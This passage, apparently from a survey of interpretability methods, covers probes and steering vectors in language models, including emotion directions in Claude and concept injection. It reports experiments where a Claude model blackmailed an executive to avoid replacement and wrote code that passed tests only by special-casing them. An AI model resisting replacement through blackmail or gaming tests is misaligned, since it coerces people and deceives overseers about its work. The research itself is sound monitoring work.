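In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the score for "aquariums" was well above the baseline when the model was told to think about them, especially at certain tokens. When it was told not to think about them, the score was much lower but still slightly above the baseline. The size of the effect varied a lot between words and sentences, but the averages showed the same pattern in every Claude model that Lindsey tested. Opus 4.1 gave very similar results when the prompt instead promised a reward, or threatened a punishment, for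 thinking about the word.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the trace of "aquariums" fades to the baseline by the final layer. Lindsey concludes that the trace has effectively no influence on the output. A probe in a later-middle layer can therefore detect a concept that is missing from both the sentence and the final-layer activations, which directly determine the next word.

A later replication tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Every model showed the trace under the "think" instruction. Under "don't think", the scores were close to those of unrelated words and often slightly higher, so the leftover trace was much smaller than the gap between the two instructions. The gap showed no clear trend with model size. This is some evidence that the gap does not come from a sophisticated ability to control one's own thoughts, which very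 small models would be unlikely to have.

Lindsey suggests a simpler explanation. The attention step consists of many "heads", each of which copies information from some of the earlier tokens. Some heads probably copy from the whole prompt rather indiscriminately, so they would carry a little of "aquariums" into every later token, even if the prompt says not to think about it. An instruction or an incentive to think about the word could mark it as important, so that the heads copy more of it. Models may have learned this from ordinary requests to talk about a topic. Neither study traced this process in the heads.

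The fading in the last layers is harder to explain. Lindsey proposes that the model becomes confident about the next word of the sentence, and that this drowns out everything else. In the open models, confidence usually did rise before the trace faded. But if rising confidence caused the fading, the trace should also have faded later for words where the model became confident later. This relationship was significant in only two models.

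### Does the probe only detect the instruction?

The presence of the word "aquariums" in the prompt cannot alone explain a difference in the probe's readings between the "think" and "don't think" prompts, since both contain the word. The incentive prompts also remove the word "don't", and differ only in whether the model will be "rewarded" or "punished".

Lindsey added controls that mention the word in a positive or negative phrase without asking the model to do anything about it. In one pair, the user says they often think about aquariums, or that they don't. The positive and negative versions differed in score much less than the instructions did, or not at all. The score therefore depends on what the prompt asks the model to do with the word.

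These controls do not rule out that the instruction only changes how strongly the attention heads copy the word forward. If so, the model would be carrying the concept in a literal sense, but describing it as "thinking about aquariums" would greatly overstate what is happening.

Another control is to describe the concept without naming it, as Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The title refers to a finding from psychology that people told not to think about a white bear may think about it more. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by different instructions, and trained linear probes for 17 concepts. The table shows the probe scores after the first layer, averaged over all tokens, and how similar the model's answers were in meaning to the concept.

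| Added instruction | Probe score | Similarity of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.275 |
| Include a white bear | 0.76 | 0.395 |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0.79 | 0.284 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white Arctic mammal | 0.66 | 0.282 |

The average behind the high score for a forbidden concept seems to include the tokens of the instruction itself, which makes the score less surprising. In another version, the researchers used only the tokens associated with the concept. At layer 0, apparently the input embeddings, the score was 0.802 whether the prompt requested or prohibited the concept, as expected before the model has processed any context. By layer 12, the score was 0.90 for requested concepts and 0.83 for prohibited ones, so the model's processing distinguishes the two instructions, but most of the score comes from the word itself.

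A probe at the last token is a better test of whether the model carries the concept forward. At that token, prohibiting a concept raised the score in the first few layers, to 0.67 at layer 3 compared with 0.39 for prompts without the concept. In deeper layers the effect weakened, while the score for requested concepts stayed high. Even the early peak may be an artefact of word order, because in the examples the prohibition ends with the name of the concept, while the request ends with "in the description". Requested concepts scored only 0.37 at layer 3, which suggests that the probe was mostly responding to how recently the word had appeared.

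The indirect instruction shows that the probe does not need the exact word. In Llama, the probe's average score across all layers was 0.55 for this instruction, compared with 0.14 for prompts without the concept and 0.77 for requests to include it. The scores followed the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. However, the probe may still be detecting the meaning of the instruction, since anyone reading about a large white Arctic mammal would also think of a white bear.

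Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that prohibited concepts leak into the answers. The similarity was slightly higher with a prohibition (0.284) than without one (0.275), but it was higher still (0.299) when the prompt prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers. The small increase is therefore weak evidence that the prohibited concept itself influenced the answer. Prohibited concepts also generally scored lower than requested ones, so the study did not find the full white bear effect.

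Lindsey's design gives better evidence than the other design that a model can represent a concept while writing about something else, because its scores come from the tokens of an unrelated sentence.

### Emotions that a text implies

In ordinary conversations, nobody tells the model what to think about, so a monitor has to detect concepts from what the text implies. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) tests how well probes can do this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

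The Anthropic researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over the stories. To get each emotion's direction, they subtracted the mean across emotions and removed the main components of the activations on neutral text. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

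They then wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has just died, and in another, the user's phone is running out of battery while someone breaks into their apartment. At the last token before Claude's reply, the direction for the intended emotion generally scored high. The "loving" direction scored high for all 12 messages, probably because Claude was about to give a sympathetic answer.

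A probe could do well on these messages by recognising words that often accompany an emotion, such as "scream" in the angry message and "terrible" in the guilty one. The researchers therefore also used messages in which only a number changes. In "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", they varied the dose from safe to dangerous, and the emotion scores changed with it.

In two versions of another message, the user feels great, has taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and wants help getting more. At the digit that differs, the scores did not clearly differ in early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" direction scored higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, and the difference was largest just before Claude's reply.

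Neither digit is frightening in itself, so the model must have combined the number with learned information about the drug. The user is cheerful, so the score does not simply follow the user's mood. The score could reflect the danger or the alarmed reply it warrants.

A reader who knows about Tylenol would be alarmed too. The probe adds evidence that the model has recognised the danger before it answers, which could be useful to an operator even if the message itself doesn't surprise them.

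The choice of layer matters for such a monitor because an early-layer probe would respond to an emotion word even where the sentence negates it. When a message says that someone is *not* feeling an emotion, the direction for that emotion still scores high at the emotion word in early layers. The score drops to near zero by the late layers, but stays high there for someone who does feel the emotion.

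Earlier context can also affect a probe's scores on text that has no particular emotion. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in exactly the same words in both versions. On the party description, the "happy" scores hardly differed in early layers, but in late layers they were still higher for the happy marriage.

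### Steering Claude's preferences and behaviour

The scores could still be a by-product that Claude does not use. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, starting with Claude's preferences among 64 activities. They had Claude choose between every pair in both orders, for 4,032 choices, and computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

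The emotion probes predicted these ratings quite well. Activities that scored high for "blissful" tended to have high ratings (r = 0.71), and those that scored high for "hostile" tended to have low ones (r = −0.74). The researchers then repeated the choices while adding an emotion direction to the activations at the tokens describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

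On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had originally chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time when steered toward "blissful" and 15% when steered toward "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering toward an emotion closely followed the original correlation between that emotion's score and the ratings (r = 0.85).

So the directions can influence Claude's choices, but it is less clear how. The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change, and they were applied to the description of the activity. Steering may have made Claude interpret the description as a more pleasant activity, rather than changing how much it liked the original activity.

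Much smaller additions affected more serious behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often. The earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at one-twentieth of the length of a typical activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" direction lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results do not depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant.

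Another experiment gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. When the researchers went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one steered transcript, Claude calmly wrote code that worked only for the kind of list in the tests. A reader could see the cheating, but nothing in the wording suggested desperation. When the researchers instead subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude's reasoning was full of capital letters and outbursts, which any reader would notice.

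This is the study's best example of a concept that affects behaviour without appearing in the text, but the researchers had induced the desperation themselves by steering the model. In a transcript without steering, the "desperate" score rose as Claude's attempts kept failing and fell when its cheat passed the tests, although a reader could have inferred the pressure from the failed attempts.

### The emotion of the moment

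The study suggests that the directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to come, and that emotion may change from one sentence to the next. A high "desperate" score therefore does not necessarily mean that Claude is in a desperate state that will last until its situation improves.

One test used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one Claude would be expected to show in reply. In one example, a user casually dismisses their chest pains, and Claude responds with concern. The emotion scores at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The scores just before the reply predicted the scores during the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

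Claude also seems to have no special direction for its own emotions. The researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI to compute separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other participant's. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular, but each was much the same whether the speaker was the human or the AI. Replacing the human and the AI with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a direction specific to Claude.

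They also searched for a lasting emotional state directly. They wrote dialogues that begin by describing how a character feels. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it or talks about something else. They used a logistic regression probe to identify the emotion from 15 options while the character was speaking. The probe was 76% accurate when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing.

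When the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the dialogues, so the earlier result may not be evidence of a lasting state.

A model can keep track of an emotion without representing it at every token. The information may stay in the activations of earlier tokens until attention retrieves it. In one experiment, a text described two people with different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them again, that person's emotion scored higher in the late layers, while the other's stayed low.

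For a monitor, this means that a low score at one token does not show that the model has lost track of an emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people experiencing an emotion, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with research on biological emotions and finds only partial support for the term. Human emotions do not have such consistent neural signatures, and the directions change Claude's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. This disagreement over what to call the effects does not affect whether the probes can detect them.

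### Putting a concept into the model

In the detection experiments above, the concept came directly or indirectly from the text. Concept injection instead adds it to the model's activations. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may add a "thought" to its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials, Lindsey adds the direction for a word such as "bread", computed with the method used for aquariums. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it names the word, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own answer.

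Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials. The added direction might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes", so Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" any more often.

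Detecting an injected concept and identifying it seem to be different abilities. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. To test identification separately, they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the word. The model detected injections most often in the middle layers, but its identification improved as the injections moved toward the later layers.

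Naming an injected concept is less surprising than noticing the injection, since adding the direction for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread" anyway. Noticing requires the model to detect that something is unusual. Macar and colleagues traced this ability to components in later layers, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker components in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values, the model noticed 10% of injections instead of 40%. Its success at naming fell less, from 58% to 46%.

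Models can also notice an injection without correctly identifying its content. In an experiment by Lederman and Mahowald that Macar and colleagues cite, models that noticed an injection often made up the injected content.

Whether a model reports an injection also depends heavily on its training. Before the training that turned it into a chat assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. The finished model made no false reports, but at a moderate injection strength it reported only 11% of the injected thoughts. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised this to 64%, with 7% false reports. The finished model therefore often failed to report injected thoughts even though its activations contained enough information to do so, which makes asking a model about its thoughts a poor substitute for a probe.

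## Testing what a probe has found

Even a probe that ranks held-out texts almost perfectly may reveal little about the model. It may have learned the task from its training labels, using the activations only as a record of the words. It may respond to particular words that a much simpler program could count. Or it may detect something that is present in the activations but has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for each of these possibilities separately, and passing one test does not guarantee passing the others.

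### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Suppose we train a probe to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The activation at a token usually identifies the word. A flexible enough probe could therefore memorise a label for each word, such as verb for "hid" and noun for "receipts", and label most words correctly even if the model had learned no grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise arbitrary labels. They first probed ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They then built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "hid" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them.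 Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
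| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large neural network and the linear probe are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is stronger but still imperfect evidence, since the probe also gets 71% of the random tags right.

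Smaller probes can memorise fewer word-tag pairs. Limiting the linear probe to ten dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 points on the random ones. Training on fewer sentences had a similar effect, presumably because a probe can learn a general rule from a few examples but has to see each word to memorise its tag. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help.

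Simpler probes are less accurate on harder tasks. When the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a neural network was 92.3% accurate and the closest equivalent of a linear probe was 89.0% accurate. The network did even better on the matching control task (93.0%), so it is hard to tell how much of its extra accuracy came from ELMo.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but layer 1 also makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real tags and the control tags. The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. A probe on a network with random weights is nearly as accurate as one on layer 2, but it depends much more on word identity, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that training had almost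 no effect on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes are more like craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, than like thermometers, the comparison Alain and Bengio made.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control task does not isolate the probe's contribution. A probe can learn random tags only if the activations make each word identifiable, so the result also depends on the model. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the model preserves word identity very well, rather than that the probe is too powerful. The objection seems right, but it mostly affects how to explain low selectivity. Under either explanation, the probe could have reached its accuracy without any representation of grammar in the model.

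### Shuffled labels and random directions

A concept monitor usually gives one label to a whole text, so the probe has no word-by-word labels to memorise. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across all texts and retrain the probe, as the Toronto team did with its ambition probe. Accuracy on held-out texts should then be close to 50%. This control mainly catches errors in the experiment, such as copies of the same text in the training and test sets. It is less demanding than Hewitt and Liang's control because shuffled labels have no pattern for the probe to carry over to new texts.

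A better equivalent would assign a random label to each topic. If the probe can predict these labels for new texts on the same topics, it can distinguish topics, so the researcher has to make sure that topic does not separate the real positives from the negatives.

Shuffling labels within groups tests whether a probe relies on one specific shortcut. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, and the model correctly answers 80% of short questions but only 20% of long ones. If there are as many short questions as long ones, a probe that detects only length has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling all the labels lowers it to 0.50, which makes the probe look informative. Shuffling the labels separately within the short and long questions leaves it at 0.80, showing that the probe relies on length.

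*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning into another run will make the model succeed. Copying activations from early in the chain works more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position lowered AUROC for all 50 probes at the paper's main layers, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The probes had therefore learned something besides position.

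Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a useless probe can score by luck. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.058, so a score of 0.60 could plausibly be luck. With 1,000 of each, it falls to 0.013, so even 0.53 would be statistically significant, though far too low for a useful monitor. A significant result only means that the activations carry some information about the label.

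Random directions are another useful comparison. Suppose two sets of texts are 4 standard deviations apart along their difference in means, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the activations had 4,096 entries and varied equally in every direction, the separation along a typical random direction would be only about 1/64 as large, and AUROC would be about 0.52. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so some random directions separate the texts much better. Trying many random directions and keeping the best amounts to training on the labels, so that direction should be tested on fresh data, like any other probe.

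*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a stricter version, which averages the differences between 30 randomly paired texts. The result has the same typical pattern of variation as a real difference in means, but no concept distinguishes the two sides.

Controls such as selectivity can show that a probe depends on information in the activations, but not that the information is the concept on the label. The earlier probe, whose deceptive training stories were longer than the honest ones, fits in a single direction, falls to chance when the labels are shuffled, and easily beats a random direction, yet it mostly detects length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

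### Does the probe read only the wording?

The most common shortcut is vocabulary. To test for it, researchers train a classifier of the same kind on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build one for unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list with one number per word, the word's frequency in the prompt adjusted for how common the word is overall (TF-IDF). A common adjustment multiplies the count by the logarithm of the number of prompts divided by the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 prompts, a word found in all of them gets a factor of log 1 = 0, and one found in ten gets log 100 ≈ 4.6. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns a weight for each entry of an activation.

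The same study also tried text classifiers based on pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. It used the strongest, the character-sequence classifier, as the baseline. This is good practice because a probe can look impressive next to a weak classifier. The length-only classifier would also have revealed the confound in our stories.

Text-only classifiers often perform nearly as well as probes. For toxic language, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.904 for a classifier using word statistics and 0.952 for a probe transferred from another model. The text classifier needed about 5,000 labelled examples to reach that score and managed only 0.836 with 500, while the transferred probe used no labels for its new target. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from what the language model had already learned about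 related words. For instance, a word-counting classifier has to learn separately that "idiot" and "moron" are insults, while a language model's activations for the two words are probably already similar.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern for steps in a model's written reasoning. Probes for step type outperformed the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. The main exception was decomposition, where the model breaks a problem into parts. The wording of this step is so stereotyped that a classifier based on word counts did slightly better than the probe.

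A probe and a text-only classifier can both do well on ordinary text, because the concept and its usual words occur together, so a narrow gap between them does not show what the probe uses. Texts with misleading wording separate the concept from its usual words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a request calls for, such as whether it requires changing something in the outside world, and tested them on 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. The probes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got the misleading aspect right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only baselines, which used short word sequences or general-purpose sentence embeddings.

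This is better evidence that a probe detects meaning, but beating a word counter shows only that the probe does more than count words. A reader could still get that meaning from the request, and a larger language model reading the same text might match the probe.

### Removing the evidence from the text

Another test is to keep the probe fixed and remove the telltale words from the text. If the score drops sharply, the probe depended on those words. *The Illusion of Intent* applied this test to probes for malicious intent and reported that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models.

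The paper interprets the collapse as evidence that the probe relies on surface features instead of an understanding of intent. But losing all information would only lower AUROC to 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scores the harmless prompt higher in more than 90% of harmless–malicious pairs, so it still detects a difference between the edited texts but ranks them in the wrong order.

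Suppose a probe's score is just the number of alarming words in a prompt. Each malicious prompt has three, and each harmless prompt has one, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Deleting the alarming words from only the malicious prompts lowers their scores to 0 while the harmless prompts still score 1, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0. The probe does depend on these words, but the drop is this large because only one set was edited. A fairer comparison would edit both sets in the same way and, as a control, delete an equal number of unrelated words to measure the effect of damaging the text.

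Removing words can also remove the concept. Without "hid", the sentence about the treasurer and the missing receipts no longer describes concealment, so a low probe score is correct. Removal is a fair test only if the label still holds after the edit. This is easier to ensure when the label describes the model's own behavior. If a system prompt tells a model to lie about a fact it knows, researchers can keep the false answer, delete the instruction and any remark about lying, and run the probe on the shortened text. The answer is still false, but the model may no longer process it as a lie, because the text no longer includes the reason to lie.

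*The Illusion of Intent* also used pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary and differ only in intent. Comparing them avoids the problems of deletion, since both prompts remain complete. Standard probes had trouble with these pairs, but training on such pairs substantially improved robustness in a pilot study.

### Is a probe that reads wording still useful?

An operator who wants to filter requests for cyberattacks may not care whether a probe detects malicious intent or the vocabulary that goes with it. A score that takes little compute and is usually right is useful in either case.

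A word-counting classifier takes even less compute than a probe and doesn't need access to the model's activations, so the probe has to do better than that classifier on the operator's own traffic. McKenzie and colleagues compared the two methods on high-stakes conversations. A classifier using word statistics did significantly worse on outside datasets than their attention probe, though both were trained on the same synthetic data. Many combinations of a probe with a language model that read the conversation also did better than either alone, which suggests that probes and language models make partly different mistakes.

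Wording is also the easiest thing for an attacker to change. For example, the probe that Google DeepMind selected for Gemini missed many attack requests once they were rewritten as stories. A test set with the usual vocabulary would not reveal that weakness.

A probe for hidden deception is meant to find what the transcript does not show. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several lines of research and concludes that access to a model's internals has helped less than hoped where the transcript already determines the answer. It cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, on which tools that only exchange text with the model beat tools that use its internals. If a text-only monitor finds the same cases as a deception probe, the probe's success on those cases is not evidence that it could find deception that leaves no trace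 in the text.

### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can detect meaning rather than words and still measure something that doesn't affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a direction may carry information about a variable without being what governs the model's choices. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and running the rest of the model on the changed values.

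Steering adds a multiple of the direction w to the activation h. Ablation removes whatever component h has along it. If w has length 1,

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

For the earlier direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation h = (3, 4, 7), the score w·h is 5. Ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 7), which scores 0. Every text scores 0 after ablation, so a probe along w can no longer distinguish between texts.

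*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes what each intervention can establish. If ablating a direction stops a behaviour, the direction was apparently necessary for it on the texts tested. If steering with the direction causes the behaviour, the direction was sufficient in that context. Sufficiency is a weak claim because the added vector may bypass the computation that normally produces the behaviour.

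Neither result shows that the direction is the model's own variable for the concept. The probe trained on long deceptive stories and short honest ones had the direction (0.45, 0.89), where the first entry is deception and the second is length. If the model's behaviour depends only on the first entry, steering one unit along this direction raises that entry by 0.45. The behaviour then changes as a researcher would hope, even though the direction mostly represents length, and steering harder strengthens the effect.

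Ablating the same direction turns a short deceptive text, (1, 0), into (0.8, −0.4). Four-fifths of the deception remains, so the behaviour may hardly change. Ablation also turns the long honest text, (0, 2), into (−0.8, 0.4), changing its deception entry from 0 to −0.8. The effect of steering along an imperfect direction is proportional to that direction's cosine with the real one, while the fraction of the concept that ablation removes is the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.45 is enough for visible steering, but ablation removes only about 20% of the concept.

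A direction that mixes concepts can also steer a model well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered a Gemma model along a combination of directions for wealth and gender, and it wrote text that was both feminine and about poverty. Few people would conclude that the model has a single variable for the combination. The researchers caution that interpretable results from steering do not by themselves establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

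*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) formally distinguishes finding a way to control a model from finding how it represents a concept. A steering experiment adds a vector to the activations and measures the resulting distribution of outputs. This can show that adding the vector controls the model's output. The claim that the model represents honesty along that vector also implies that the model uses it to compute outputs without the intervention. That would need further evidence, such as the same effect on other kinds of text, effects limited to the concept, and interventions that combine with the rest of the computation in the expected way.

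*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) looked for the same effect in web agents, which are models that operate websites, and did not find it. The researchers steered the agents away from naming page elements that do not exist, using a direction from a probe on one prompt format. When they used the same direction with a different format, the results differed at every steering strength, so the effect depended on the format. They also counted how often steering fixed a wrong answer and how often it broke a correct one. The second count matters because a direction that merely disrupts the model will occasionally fix a wrong answer.

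### When an intervention has no effect

Removing (ablating) a direction that predicts a behaviour does not always change that behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model abandons its answer, and ablated them in three models. Ablating a direction with a probe performance of 0.632 had no effect, although that performance was statistically significant in a test that shuffled labels within each question. Ablating a direction at 0.710 also had no effect, while ablating one at 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

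This fits the arithmetic above, in which a direction that only partly matches the real one removes very little. The study suggests that the directions reported in papers on probes and papers on steering effects often differ in quality, but it does not set a general threshold based on three models.

A failed ablation can also underestimate how much the model uses a concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model often keeps the same information at several tokens. If researchers remove it at one token, attention can recover it from another. The study therefore steers features in both directions instead of ablating them. Removing the direction at every token and in every later layer makes ablation a stronger test, but also disturbs more of the model.

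Steering can fail when a concept, such as answering correctly, is easy to predict but hard to produce. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for successful answers, including the probe's weights, the difference in means and directions trained for the purpose. Steering changed the outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently improved success on new questions. One trained direction increased reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks. The evaluations were small, but the result is plausible, since a signal that the model is about to make a mistake need not contain the correct answer.

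### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with the same family of directions they had tested as probes, from the discriminant at small λ to the difference in means at very large λ. The concepts were again truthfulness and sentiment.

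For truthfulness, they steered each model as it processed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a restaurant or shop review, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how far steering shifted the model's next-word prediction from words like "terrible" toward words like "great".

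Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more, so comparing directions at the same strength would be unfair. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared each direction's effect at the strength where steering changed the model's next-word predictions by the same small, fixed amount. They measured this change on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The table shows the best values of λ as multiples of τ, the average within-class variance. It counts every direction within one standard error of the best.

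| Concept | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% |

In every case the best steering direction lies closer to the difference in means. A direction that steers a model can still be a poor probe. Gemma's difference in means steered the model, but as a probe it was only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

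The geometry explains much of this. In the truthfulness experiments, the probe at λ = τ points well away from the difference in means because it has to cancel noise. If only the part of a push along the difference in means affects the answer, most of a push along the probe's direction is wasted. With the side effect held fixed, the model can be pushed somewhat harder along the probe's direction, but not nearly hard enough to compensate. A prediction based on these two factors alone gave the right region for the best steering direction in all six cases. It underestimated the effect in some, notably in Gemma, so other parts of the push can matter too.

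Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, using six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering lay further toward the difference in means. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of these and partly overlapped in the other four. The exception was truthfulness in an early Llama layer, where the difference in means did not steer at all.

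The advantage of intermediate directions over the difference in means was less stable. For sentiment, the best one steered 27 to 56% more strongly, partly because the probe had been computed from long reviews while the steering prompts were short. When the researchers used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six cases.

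These experiments measured probabilities, not whether the model's answers became more accurate, and they covered only a few concepts, one truthfulness benchmark and single directions. Still, they give good reason to test a probe before reusing it as a steering vector. If steering along a probe's weights does little, the model may still use the concept, and a researcher should try steering along the difference in means before concluding that it doesn't.

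A further experiment shows why steering needs a random control. The researchers steered the models toward "I don't know" on questions about obscure facts. Among questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the rate of declining to answer by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Among questions the model had consistently given the same wrong answer to, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points. Uncertain answers are therefore fairly easy to change by steering in any direction, but the chosen direction has a much larger effect than a random one.

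### Carrying directions between models

If two models represent a concept in the same way, a direction that detects it in one should also detect it in the other. The models' activations have different axes and sometimes different lengths, so Sadeghi and Becker first fitted a linear map between them, using neutral text without concept labels.

Probes and steering vectors transfer between models differently. Steering model B with a vector from model A requires mapping the vector from A to B and adding it to B's activations. Using A's probe in B instead requires mapping B's activations to A and applying the probe there. If M is the matrix that maps B's activations to A's, the probe w becomes Mᵀw in B. Probes transferred to Gemma as if they were steering vectors kept almost none of their performance.

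With the correct method used for each, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe across 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The transferred difference in means kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, which was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. The models therefore seem more similar in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed.

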